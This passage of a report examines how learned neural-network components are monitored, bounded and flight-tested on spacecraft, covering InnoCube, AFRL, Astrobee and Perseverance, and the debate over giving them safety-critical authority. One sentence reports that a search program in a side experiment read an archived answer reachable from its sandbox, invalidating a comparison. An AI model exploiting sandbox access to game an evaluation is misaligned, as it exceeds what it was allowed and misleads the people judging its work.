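An unfamiliar picture does harm only if the network gets it wrong. If the network in the last example handles half of the unfamiliar pictures correctly, only about 0.5% of the alarms are for unfamiliar pictures that it misjudges. The centreline network was trained only on pictures taken at 9 a.m., yet it performed better at noon than in the morning. A detector that rejected everything unlike the training data could have stopped the network at noon, when it performed better.

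A network can also misclassify familiar pictures. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, report that one network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had trained on. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures in 54 combinations of network and data. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

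Dario and colleagues tested three real monitors on a network that finds runways. One checks whether the aircraft is inside the approved landing path. Another looks for unusual brightness, colour or detail in the picture. The last compares values inside the network with those from training pictures it got right. On 2,212 synthetic test pictures, their results give:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected (% of all pictures) | Correct answers rejected (% of all pictures) | Accepted answers that are wrong |
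|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Landing path | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unusual picture | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures. The answers they accepted were only slightly more reliable than answers given without monitors. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have left 20.2% of the accepted answers wrong. Dario and colleagues, who used simple monitors and a strict definition of a correct answer, conclude that such monitors reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

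The unusual-picture monitor was much better with damaged pictures. When the researchers added heavy noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time and the monitor rejected every picture. But in moderate fog, the network was still right on 74% of pictures, and the monitor rejected most of the ones it got right. The monitor is therefore better at detecting a failing camera than an ordinary mistake by the network.

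*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking for specific features that the network relies on to land, and discarding its output if they are absent. This could catch cases where the image looks normal and the output is confident, but the network has detected none of the runway features it needs.

### Bounds on the error

Instead of raising an alarm, software can attach an error bound to each answer. Conformal prediction, one way to calculate it, uses calibration pictures that played no part in training and whose correct answers engineers know. They run the network on *n* such pictures, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and choose an acceptable failure rate *α*. The bound *τ* is the error at position

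⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

in the list, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 pictures and an *α* of 0.1, it is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 12 centimetres, the true distance should be within 12 centimetres of the network's estimate at least 90% of the time:

P(new error ≤ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

This works because a new picture from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, and 900 of them are within the bound. The argument does not depend on how the network works. A docking monitor could then subtract 12 centimetres from every estimated distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) similarly uses such a bound as a margin when planning how an aircraft's fuel probe should meet the hose.

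One failure in ten is far too many for a bound that protects a crew. For one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 calibration pictures, since with fewer the rank it specifies is beyond the end of the list. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the failures may all occur in one approach with a bad sun angle. On Dolgov's synthetic pictures, a 90% bound on position held for 93% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 81% of the farthest fifth.

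Real pictures violate the assumption that all the data come from the same source. In harsh light, Dolgov's 90% bounds on orientation contained the true orientation only 9–15% of the time. For the network trained without altered pictures, the bounds would have to include about 78% of all possible orientations to restore 90% coverage, which would make them useless for steering.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) used a more accurate network that locates 11 points on Tango, with bounds that widen where the network is less confident. When calibrated on synthetic pictures, the 90% bounds contained the true position and orientation in 80.4% of photographs in soft light and 66.0% in harsh light. Some failures were obvious because no position fitted all the points. But in 8.0% of the soft-light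 photographs and 18.1% of the harsh-light ones, the software gave a plausible range that excluded the correct answer.

The researchers then used image-conversion software to make the calibration pictures look like the photographs without moving the satellite, so the known answers still applied. With one converter, coverage rose to 93.6% in soft light and 92.9% in harsh light, and undetected failures fell to 2.9% in both. The converter also widened the bounds and made the position estimate less accurate, increasing its median error in soft light from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres.

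The improvement depends on the coverage level chosen. At 95%, the original synthetic calibration already covered more than 96% of both sets, while calibration with the converted pictures fell slightly short of 95%. The researchers had also trained the converter on the test photographs, though without their correct answers. Before reaching its target, a mission might have only laboratory photographs. It could take real pictures from a safe distance and recalibrate with another sensor's measurements, but the target would look different again up close.

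## Learned components that have flown

Trained networks have begun to steer satellites and small robots in space, although no crew's survival has depended on one. Earlier networks in orbit mostly handled sensor data, so a mistake would lose information, whereas a mistake by the newer ones could point a satellite the wrong way or cause a collision. How much a flight justifies trusting such a component depends on what the component could command, what safeguards it had, and what people still did.

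| Flight | What the learned component produced | What stood behind it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee robot, February 2025 | A first guess at a path | A conventional program that corrected the path and enforced the safety limits | Ran a test session |
| Astrobee robot, May 2025 | Forces and torques | An automatic switch to the standard controller | Started a second docking attempt after the first failed |
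| InnoCube satellite, October to December 2025 | Torques for the reaction wheels | Limits on wheel speed and rotation, with automatic shutdown | Sent the target orientations |
| Perseverance rover, December 2025 | Waypoints for two drives, chosen on Earth | A simulation of the drives | Reviewed the route before sending it |
| US Air Force Research Laboratory CubeSat, reported July 2026 | Orientations for the satellite | Conventional software that carried them out | Uploaded the network, then left it alone |

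The table leaves out autonomy that engineers wrote by hand, which news reports often call AI too. Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space 1 in 1999, followed written rules and models, and Perseverance avoids rocks with conventional software. Some cases are unclear. Defence Connect's *Shield AI demonstrates Hivemind autonomy in orbit aboard NOVI satellite* reports that a company's "artificial intelligence technology" operated on a satellite in low orbit, but that phrase is not enough to show that a trained network was in command.

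### A network that turned a satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software that controls these wheels was replaced with a small neural network. Once a second, the network took in 39 numbers describing the satellite's current and previous states and the network's last command, and calculated a torque for each wheel.

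An earlier project planned to test a learned controller on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite. A network would have adjusted the commands of a conventional controller, but the team ran the complete system only in simulation and on the ground.

The Würzburg team trained its network entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. The simulator rewarded the network for reducing the pointing error, especially for getting within about 1° of the target, and penalised fast rotation. Because the real satellite would differ from the simulated one, the team varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% about each axis and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber. The final round of training took a billion steps, which at one command per second would be almost 32 years of flight.

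That final round was necessary because the safety limits changed after launch. The operators now wanted the satellite to rotate no faster than 20° per second about any axis, and the existing network had learned without that limit. The team tested it anyway on 30 October 2025, using software that reduced excessive commands. The network brought the satellite within 1° of the target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded test. The team then trained the network further, adding a penalty for rotating faster than 10° per second. It also penalized abrupt changes in the commands, because the network might otherwise have obtained its rewards by jumping between extreme commands.

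On 17 December the new version performed seven manoeuvres in a row, all ending within 1° of the target. Once the satellite had settled, the largest error on any axis was 0.91°, and the average on each axis was at most 0.13°. Two days earlier it had completed six more varied manoeuvres to the same standard.

The satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle across the seven manoeuvres, compared with 34 in simulation. The real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed, and could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. The simulator included neither problem, so it is encouraging that the network still reached its targets. A satellite with minutes to spare can tolerate such a delay, but it could be fatal during a landing.

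InnoCube's standard controller reached the 1° target in only three of the same seven manoeuvres, though it gave smoother commands than the network. This does not show that networks control satellites better, because the standard controller had been tuned by hand for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was about 17°. Djebko and colleagues present its results as a reference, not a contest.

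Another limitation is that the pointing errors come from the same gyroscope readings that the network used, and InnoCube has no star tracker to provide an accurate outside reference. With a steady gyroscope error of 0.01° per second, the satellite would drift one degree in 100 seconds and the results would not show it. The flight is therefore good evidence that the network could drive the measured error towards zero, but weaker evidence of where the satellite was actually pointing.

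### InnoCube's safeguards

The main danger was that a faulty controller would spin the satellite too fast, which could strain its flexible antennas and interfere with communication and solar power. The team built a safety cage of the kind ECSS recommends. It limited the speed of the wheels, which also limits how much rotation any controller can cause. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest, the satellite's rotation rate is

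satellite rate = wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia

The first two wheels could turn at up to 1,500 revolutions per minute, or 157 radians per second. Using the published inertias, the fastest rotation about the first axis is

5.68 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × 157 / 0.0428 ≈ 0.21 radians per second

or about 12° per second. The satellite is much easier to spin about its long axis, so the limit on that wheel was only 700 revolutions per minute. Even so, the same calculation gives about 24° per second, slightly over the 20° limit. A separate monitor therefore also checked the rotation rate itself.

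If any limit was broken, the cage would switch off the network and leave the satellite idle until an operator reset it. Idling was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. No experiment triggered the cage.

### A network that chose where to point

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced "neural network control of satellite bus in orbit," a less direct kind of control. The network ran on a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cube-shaped units. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the network chose waypoints, which here means orientations for the satellite, and that conventional attitude control turned the satellite to them. The goal was to keep a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction and at least 45° away from the Sun.

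The team began with a textbook model of the satellite's motion and ran thousands of simulations, including searches for conditions in which the network would fail. It then moved to a more realistic simulator, followed by ten tests with the network running on the spacecraft's processor, which exchanged messages with a simulated satellite. For the last eight ground tests, the team added a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board and real reaction wheels.

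The processor tests showed that the network was sending new waypoints too often, before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, and that the calculation of the waypoint commands contained an error. Feeding the processor recorded data and checking its answers could easily have missed the timing problem, because recorded data does not change in response to the network's commands. In the hardware tests, the team did not yet inject faults such as a failing sensor or wheel.

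In orbit, the Sun moved towards the direction in which the sensor was supposed to point. The network turned the sensor away and kept it at least the required 45° from the Sun throughout. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor went more than 30° off its target direction, so the satellite no longer met its pointing requirement.

Some loss of pointing may have been unavoidable. The sensor could lean at most 30° from the chosen direction, so with the Sun 10° from that direction, leaning directly away would put the sensor only 40° from the Sun. Once the Sun is within 15°, no orientation satisfies both the pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements, and in that case giving up the pointing was the right choice.

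The flight also carried a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from the network's internal values. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the pointing went out of tolerance. BetterNet also rated the situation as similar to its simulated training data, so it was warning of poor performance in familiar conditions. Most of the detectors in the previous section look for unfamiliar inputs and would not be expected to give such a warning.

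A warning 350 seconds ahead would give a backup, or a controller in contact at the time, long enough to take over. But the Sun's movement is predictable, so a short conventional program could calculate when the two requirements would conflict. In low orbit, the Sun can shift by about 4° a minute relative to a direction that turns with the orbit, or about 23° in 350 seconds. A failure that nobody could have predicted from the geometry would be a harder test for the watchdog. One flight also provides little evidence of how often it would give false alarms.

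AFRL ran both the watchdog and the guardrails (its name for runtime assurance) in shadow mode during the flight, so the watchdog could not have acted on its warning. The flight lasted less than one orbit and involved no human intervention. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results for later work.

The ground tests matched the flight closely, with orientation usually differing by less than 5°. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison supports the simulator's accuracy, but the team had not predicted the flight that closely in advance.

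### Filters on drones and space processors

Earlier AFRL-sponsored trials give some idea of how a safety filter behaves with real measurements. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones in a caged laboratory to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. They chose four of the 20 networks they had trained, which completed the inspection in 40%, 59%, 78% and 93% of simulated runs.

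In six experiments, a drone followed a simulated flight, and its real position did not affect the commands. The researchers then repeated three of the experiments using motion-capture measurements of the drone's position, which exposed the network and the filter to measurement noise and the drone's imperfect flying.

In one experiment, a conventional controller deliberately steered towards a collision while the filter tried to keep the centres of the two craft at least 10 metres apart. Each craft was treated as a sphere with a radius of 5 metres, so anything closer counted as a collision. The controlled craft stayed outside the limit with simulated positions, but with measured positions it crossed the limit and then hovered around it. The filter therefore failed to prevent a collision, although it stopped the controller from driving the craft on to the other's centre. Dunlap and colleagues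 suggest a version that allows for disturbances, which would in effect add a safety margin. The test was severe, because the laboratory scale made an error of 1.5 centimetres count as about a metre in space.

In the other two repeated experiments, the noise sent the drone towards a laboratory wall, and a second filter on the drone stopped it. The spacecraft filter had no rule about walls because there are none in orbit. A filter on a real spacecraft could likewise fail to protect it from any hazard the designers left out.

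The filter hindered the inspection even when it worked. In a run with simulated positions, it often slowed the craft to enforce speed limits. The craft used less propellant than it did without the filter, but did not finish the inspection.

Another concern was whether spacecraft processors could run this software fast enough. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed it on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor. The networks were easily fast enough, as their slowest calculation took 5.3 milliseconds on a commercial board and 0.16 milliseconds on the radiation-tolerant processor.

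The filters varied much more. On the radiation-tolerant processor, the simplest kind, which uses a formula for the safe region, typically took 0.12 milliseconds and never more than 0.42. A kind that needs a more general solver typically took between 4 and 15 milliseconds, but the researchers stopped some of its calculations after 60 seconds because they still hadn't finished. A filter like that needs a deadline and a fallback command in case it misses it.

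The researchers estimate that ten commands a second would be enough for the inspection, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. They conclude that every kind of filter except the slow one can meet this, but a run of the simplest filter took 148 milliseconds on a commercial board. Timing tests can also cover little flight time, since 10,000 calculations at ten a second amount to only 17 minutes.

### Astrobee on the space station

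Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. Two teams tested learned components on it in 2025 and gave them very different amounts of authority.

In the February test, a network only helped a conventional program plan the robot's path. The program starts with a rough path, normally a straight line, and improves it repeatedly until it meets limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, trained the network on about 13,000 solved examples to suggest a better starting path. This cut the number of repetitions by 60% when the robot had to rotate, and by 50% among obstacles like those in the training data.

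A poor suggestion from the network should therefore slow planning without reducing safety, because the conventional program still checks the path. That holds only if there is time to spare. If a lander's planner has one second and a bad first guess makes it take three, the lander has no path when it needs one, unless it has kept an earlier path that is still safe.

The US Naval Research Laboratory gave its network direct control of a robot. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 10,000 simulated robots in parallel. The task began with a half-metre move without turning and became harder over 22 levels, with more varied targets and changes in the robot's mass. In simulation, the network that flew ended within 10 centimetres and 20° of its target in about 92% of trials. An otherwise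 similar network that started with the harder task did so in about 10%.

On 27 May 2025, the network attempted eight manoeuvres on the station in about seven minutes. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, report that it undocked the robot, turned it 20° each way and moved it half a metre. The first attempt to dock failed. The robot's software detected that the position error was too large and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the robot lost its radio link while docking.

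This was Simplex in practice. A real fault occurred, control switched to the standard controller, and the robot recovered. The team could not determine the cause but suspects that the robot's position estimate was wrong, perhaps because the station was moving. If so, the safeguard had an important weakness, because the standard controller relies on the same position estimates and a larger error could have caused it to steer the robot wrongly as well.

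The network was less accurate than the standard controller in every comparison that Chapin and colleagues describe, but its movements stayed within the robot's tolerances. They think the benefit is that controllers for new tasks can be trained quickly, and they say that safety guarantees need further research.

### Planning drives on Mars

A learned component can do useful work for a distant spacecraft without running on board. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's AI model Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Claude chose a series of waypoints based on orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. The engineers checked the commands in a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

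The engineers also compared the route with pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not used. These showed some sand ripples more clearly, so the engineers adjusted the waypoints there. The radio delay hardly matters for this kind of correction, because a parked rover can wait for hours while people review the plan. The drives are good evidence that a language model can help with planning, but they provide little evidence about whether it could safely control a rover by itself.

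### The record on crewed vehicles

There is no public evidence that a learned component has held safety-critical authority on a crewed spacecraft, including Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Takes on Mission Control as Artemis II Heads for the Moon* credits AI systems with monitoring life support and plotting trajectories during the flight, but also calls them "advanced algorithms", which could equally describe conventional software. NASA describes conventional primary and backup flight software on Orion, with optical navigation on separate computers, and does not identify a trained network in any of these roles.

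*The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, by Wang and Delgado, describes an assistant that NASA has developed for the ground engineers who monitor the Orion capsule's flight software. It uses several language models to search flight rules and records of past problems, and it cites its sources. The engineers still make the decisions. A wrong answer could mislead them, but the assistant cannot send commands to the capsule.

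Wang and Delgado also list hazard detection for landers and automatic adjustment of life support among the AI capabilities and interests of engineers at the Johnson Space Center. Such uses could bring learned components much closer to safety-critical roles, but Wang and Delgado do not list any as having flown.

The Astrobee flights came closest, because a network moved a robot inside a station with people aboard. But the robot has a mass of only about nine kilograms, so at 0.2 metres per second it would hit an astronaut with about as much energy as an apple dropped from 18 centimetres. The absence of other cases is weaker evidence for commercial and foreign spacecraft, because their builders publish less about their software.

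### What a few clean runs can show

Successful flights are valuable because they expose a component to conditions that no simulator reproduces exactly. As evidence of a low failure rate, however, a handful of them is very weak. If eight independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* comes from

(1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.31

The component could therefore still fail almost one time in three. (The 3/*n* shortcut is less accurate for so few runs.) The same method gives these bounds for the flights and tests above:

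| Evidence | Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL's flight, counted as one success | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| AFRL's hardware tests, if all eight were clean | 8 | 0 | 31% |
| InnoCube's manoeuvres on 15 and 17 December | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Astrobee's manoeuvres in May 2025 | 8 | 1 | 47% |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the runs were not fully independent. InnoCube's 13 manoeuvres took place in two sessions of about 15 minutes each, on one satellite with the same three wheels. The Astrobee result also fits its simulations quite well. At the 92% success rate seen in training, the network would complete eight manoeuvres without a failure about half the time.

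AFRL's thousands of simulations could support a much lower bound, but only for the simulated satellite. Problems appeared in the processor tests that had not appeared in those simulations.

The flights provide even less evidence about the safeguards, although a safety argument based on runtime assurance depends mainly on them. InnoCube's cage never needed to intervene, and AFRL's guardrails were not allowed to do so. The only rescue among these flights was Astrobee's switch to its standard controller, and one success leaves the failure rate of the switch almost unknown. Operators could learn more without waiting for a network to fail by commanding it to exceed a limit that is harmless to exceed and checking whether the safeguard stops it. ESA similarly tested its cargo ship's escape manoeuvre in space before the first approach to the station.

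## Whether learned components should hold safety-critical authority

Writers disagree about whether a learned component should ever control something that could kill a crew, partly because they have different spacecraft in mind, and a handful of flights cannot settle the question. *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Tremper, 2026) says that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknowns of space travel and keep people safe. *Space tech* (Science News, 2026), a newsletter that draws on Tremper's reporting, adds that AI copes badly with unprecedented events and that human experts should make the final decisions. *AI is ready to run spacecraft* (Halliwell, 2026) expects AI to be able to help run spacecraft soon and asks whether the industry will let it. But Halliwell is writing about satellite constellations, which are becoming too large for people to manage. A satellite that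 points the wrong way for an hour usually costs only money, so one can agree with Halliwell and still oppose learned control of a crewed landing.

Many engineers take a position between these. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, would let a learned component act within limits that simpler, trusted software enforces. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025) and the 2026 testing framework by Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation largely agree. Hobbs led the work on both, so they are not independent endorsements.

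### The case against

The case against giving learned components this authority has three premises:

1. A function whose failure could kill people needs strong evidence that it will work.
2. Present methods cannot supply that evidence for learned components.
3. Runtime limits protect only against hazards that engineers can state and sensors can detect.

AIAA thinks that certifiers, when they demand strong evidence, usually concentrate on proving safety when they should be managing risk. It would have engineers judge each test or analysis by its "return on assurance", the confidence it provides for its cost, and let them make up for a less thoroughly checked design by restricting where the system operates. The criticism is fair for expensive checks that reveal little, such as full code coverage of a neural network.

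But managing a risk requires some idea of its size, and AIAA itself doubts that likelihood is a good measure for this kind of software. A frozen network is deterministic, but a slightly different input may produce a very different command, so engineers can't give it an average time between failures as they can for a valve. AIAA thinks they probably need a substitute measure and that there may be no general one. Restricting operation also helps a crew less than it helps a drone, because a drone can stay on the ground in fog, while a lander that has begun its descent has to cope with whatever conditions it meets.

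Engineers can already prove useful properties of small neural networks with a few numerical inputs, so the premise that present methods cannot provide such proofs holds mainly for large networks that interpret images. The lack of proof for those networks is a reason for caution about automating the task at all. It is only a weak reason to prefer a conventional program, which may have no precise specification either.

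Runtime limits cover many of the hazards most likely to kill a crew, including collisions, excessive speed and loss of control. AIAA would therefore put the burden of proof on the runtime assurance rather than the network. For perception, it recommends research into voting among learned components and into redundant systems that use different sources of data. This research is worth pursuing, but voting protects much less when the components make the same mistakes. AIAA also lists the assurance of learned perception as an unsolved problem.

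Science News's warning about unprecedented events deserves attention because nobody can write a limit for an event that nobody has thought of. AIAA similarly observes that aerospace systems now rely largely on people to handle failures their designers didn't foresee. That is a good reason to leave people in charge whenever they have time to act. It is a weak argument against using a network in the last second before a rocket explodes, when the only alternative is conventional software, whose programmers may not have foreseen the event either.

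### The case in favour

The opposite case also has three premises:

1. Some missions need decisions faster than people can make them.
2. Learned methods make some of those decisions better than conventional software.
3. A verified fallback limits the harm when a learned component is wrong.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for speed, but it supports automation in general, not machine learning in particular. In the 1960s, the Saturn V could trigger an abort automatically using fixed limits, and AIAA cautions that machine learning is only one way to build an autonomous system. The Planetary Report suggests that onboard intelligence could help crews in deep space rely less on Earth, but conventional software can do some of that too.

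Whether learned components outperform conventional ones depends on the task. The evidence for steering is mixed, since Astrobee's standard controller was more accurate than the network that replaced it. The case for learned components is stronger in interpreting images, where the conventional alternatives are weakest, but a component that performs better on average can still be more dangerous.

Suppose a conventional detector leads a lander to choose dangerous ground once in 200 landings on familiar terrain and once in 50 on unfamiliar terrain. A network does so only once in 1,000 landings on familiar terrain but once in 5 on unfamiliar terrain. If *q* is the share of landings that meet unfamiliar terrain, the network is safer when

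0.001(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* < 0.005(1 − *q*) + 0.02*q*

which requires *q* to be below about 2.2%. The network is five times safer in the conditions engineers tested, but they would have to be confident that fewer than one landing in 46 would fall outside those conditions. They might be, at a site where earlier landers had photographed the ground. For the first landing in a new region, they would be guessing.

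### What a fallback leaves for learning to do

The premise about fallbacks leads to a dilemma. There seems to be little reason to fly the network if the fallback can do the whole job safely, but if no safe fallback exists, it is unclear what limits the harm.

Many fallbacks can keep a vehicle safe but can't complete its mission. Auto GCAS can pull a fighter out of a dive but can't fly the rest of the sortie, and the safing computer on ESA's cargo ship could back the ship away from the station but couldn't dock it. A network paired with such a fallback can add a great deal, because it performs the mission the fallback can't. If a conventional controller can also complete the mission, the network has to offer a measurable benefit, such as using less propellant. On a crewed vehicle, a small saving would rarely justify adding more parts that could fail.

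A crew often has no such fallback. An uncrewed craft can wait in safe mode for contact, but AIAA calls waiting until the fuel runs out "clearly not viable" with people aboard. When waiting is impossible and no other controller can do the job, the main limit on the harm is the network's own error rate. A conventional program in the same position would have no fallback either, so this doesn't rule the network out. The choice is then between two error rates that engineers know only imprecisely. Slightly better test results would not be a convincing reason to choose the network, but a tenth as many errors in realistic and varied tests might be. The programme would also have to consider not flying the mission.

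### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues describe the main obstacle as a "trust gap". Engineers don't trust these systems enough to test them extensively, because the systems have had too little testing. One way to close this gap is to test in steps, each of which needs only the confidence gained in the one before. The steps run from simulation through flight hardware to orbit, and Hobbs and colleagues link them to technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale on which level 7 means testing a prototype in its real operating environment.

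The early steps are valuable because they reveal errors without endangering anything. But a readiness level describes how realistic the tests were, so it is a poor measure of how often the component fails. One successful flight can bring a network to level 7 while the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 95%.

AIAA wants some flight tests to come sooner. For technologies below level 7, it recommends building the simplest useful version, flying it, and correcting the assumptions that turn out to be wrong. This makes sense on a small satellite, but on a crewed spacecraft only if the component cannot hurt the crew.

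Shadow mode offers realistic conditions without that danger, but it is a poor test of steering. Suppose a network has a bias that would make a ship drift sideways by one centimetre per second. In shadow mode the trusted controller keeps the ship centred, so each of the network's commands looks almost right. If the network were in control and did not correct the drift, the ship would be 60 centimetres off after a minute. The network would then be receiving images from a position the ship had never reached in the test.

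Shadow mode suits an abort trigger much better, because the trigger does not affect the flight until it fires. But real failures are rare. Showing that a trigger misses fewer than one failure in 50 takes about 150 failures without a miss. If one launch in 100 fails, that would require about 15,000 launches.

Giving the network authority within enforced limits avoids the problem with steering. Hobbs and colleagues argue that guardrails make testing more efficient because they correct the network near a limit and let the test continue. Engineers can then collect data close to the limits, where it is most useful, and see how the network responds to the results of its own commands. They could gain this experience on cargo ships before any crewed ship relied on the same network, as long as the guardrails protected the station.

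There is a precedent for earning trust on uncrewed spacecraft. According to an interview in Scientific American's *How NASA's Search for ET Relies on Advanced AI*, autonomous software controlled the Earth-observing satellite EO-1 for more than 12 years, issuing about three million commands and making over 60,000 observations. That software relied mainly on planning methods rather than neural networks, and an error would usually have meant losing an observation. A similar record is possible for docking, which cargo spacecraft do regularly, but hardly possible for rare emergencies or the first landing in an unexplored place.

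### Learning on the ground and flying a certified rule

Engineers can also use AI to design a controller and then leave the AI on the ground. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tasks: docking under a speed limit, pursuing a target that manoeuvres, and controlling a spacecraft's orientation. The spacecraft would carry a short formula and a mathematical certificate that the formula has a stated property.

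For docking and pursuit, the formula is *u* = *Kz*, where *z* lists the positions and speeds and *K* is a set of adjustable numbers. The certificate is a function *V*(*z*) = *z*<sup>T</sup>*Pz*, which is positive everywhere except at the target. If *V* gets smaller at every step, the spacecraft must be approaching the target.

A small example shows how such a certificate works. Let *x* be a ship's distance from the port in metres and *v* the rate at which that distance changes, in metres per second. Each second, *x* becomes *x* + *v* and *v* becomes *v* + *u*. Take the rule *u* = −*x* − 2*v* and the certificate

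*V* = 3*x*² + 4*xv* + 3*v*²

Substituting the new values of *x* and *v* gives

*V* − *V*<sub>new</sub> = *x*² + *v*²

The right-hand side is positive unless the ship is at rest at the port, so *V* falls in every other state. Those two lines cover every starting distance and speed, which no finite number of simulations could do.

The search for good numbers repeats a cycle:

1. A language model or random mutation proposes numbers for a controller and its certificate together.
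2. A conventional program checks the certificate. For docking and pursuit it uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot make a false condition look true.
3. The search ranks certified designs ahead of uncertified ones and uses the best as starting points for the next round.
4. At the end, only a certified design can be the result. The best run of each method also gets a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

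Nobody has to trust the language model, because a bad proposal fails the check. In a side experiment that gave the model more freedom, one search program read an archived answer that was accessible from its sandbox. That invalidates a comparison between search programs, but it would not let a false certificate pass.

The AI models' contribution was modest. On docking and pursuit, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the standard classical methods in every run. But a classical optimiser that chose its certificates for the same objective did about as well as both models on docking. On pursuit, it beat Sol and did slightly worse than Astra. On orientation control, the median result of every search was worse than that of a hand-tuned rule.

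The checking mattered much more. Jain and colleagues ran the docking search with and without the rule that retains certified designs. Every run with the rule found new certified designs, and no run without it did. They then tried to certify 9,399 controllers from the unverified search and succeeded with only two. Engineers who want a provable controller should therefore search for the controller and its proof together.

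The proof still depends on the model of the spacecraft. The certificate in the small example doesn't account for any limit on thrust. If the thrusters can change the speed by at most one metre per second each second, a ship that starts at rest 10 metres away reaches the port at three metres per second and crashes. Jain and colleagues proved some of their docking results with a thrust limit included, but people still have to notice which limits matter.

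This approach is attractive for steering because the flight software is a formula that reviewers can read and existing rules cover. It is much less useful for perception, where nobody can state precisely what the certificate should prove.

### Learning in flight

A network that continues to train during the mission is the hardest case. Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to reach that point gradually. Engineers now train networks on the ground and freeze them before use. They might next keep training on the ground with mission data and periodically send up new weights. Training on board would come later, and Hobbs and colleagues exclude its verification from their framework.

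When updates come from the ground, engineers can test new weights in a simulator and then in shadow mode, and even at Mars the radio delay hardly matters. Onboard training removes most of that protection. If a spacecraft issues one command a second and updates its network every hour, no version issues more than 3,600 commands. Even if all of them were correct and independent, engineers could not use them to support a claimed failure rate lower than about 1 in 1,200, and the spacecraft would already have replaced that version.

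The update can also make the watchdog unreliable. BetterNet, the watchdog on the US Air Force CubeSat, predicts a particular network's performance from patterns inside it. Retraining changes those patterns, so engineers would have to refit the watchdog before relying on it again. A safety filter avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any controller. In-flight learning is therefore easiest to justify where the filter covers every serious hazard and the learning cannot change the filter or its model of the spacecraft.

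The Keck Institute for Space Studies put this problem on the agenda for its October 2026 symposium. It proposed to investigate spacecraft that monitor and govern themselves in flight, under the heading "assurance as a system function", and asked how to assure the algorithms that do the monitoring and revise the spacecraft's internal models. The institute was proposing research, not endorsing the flight of such systems. In the accompanying short course, James Keane of JPL included the question "Is autonomy essential?" in a talk on future science missions.

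Conventional software can provide some of the benefits of learned components. If a thruster weakens, a short program can estimate its remaining strength and pass that single number to the controller. Engineers can prove the controller safe for any strength between, say, 60% and 100% of normal, and have the spacecraft back away if the estimate falls outside that range.

### Choosing a landing site

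Finding safe ground for a lander is the hardest practical case, because the network has an advantage and there may be no independent way to check it. Engineers can reduce the danger by allowing the network only to reject sites that a conventional detector or a map made from orbit has already identified as acceptable. The lander can then land on a boulder only if both methods missed it.

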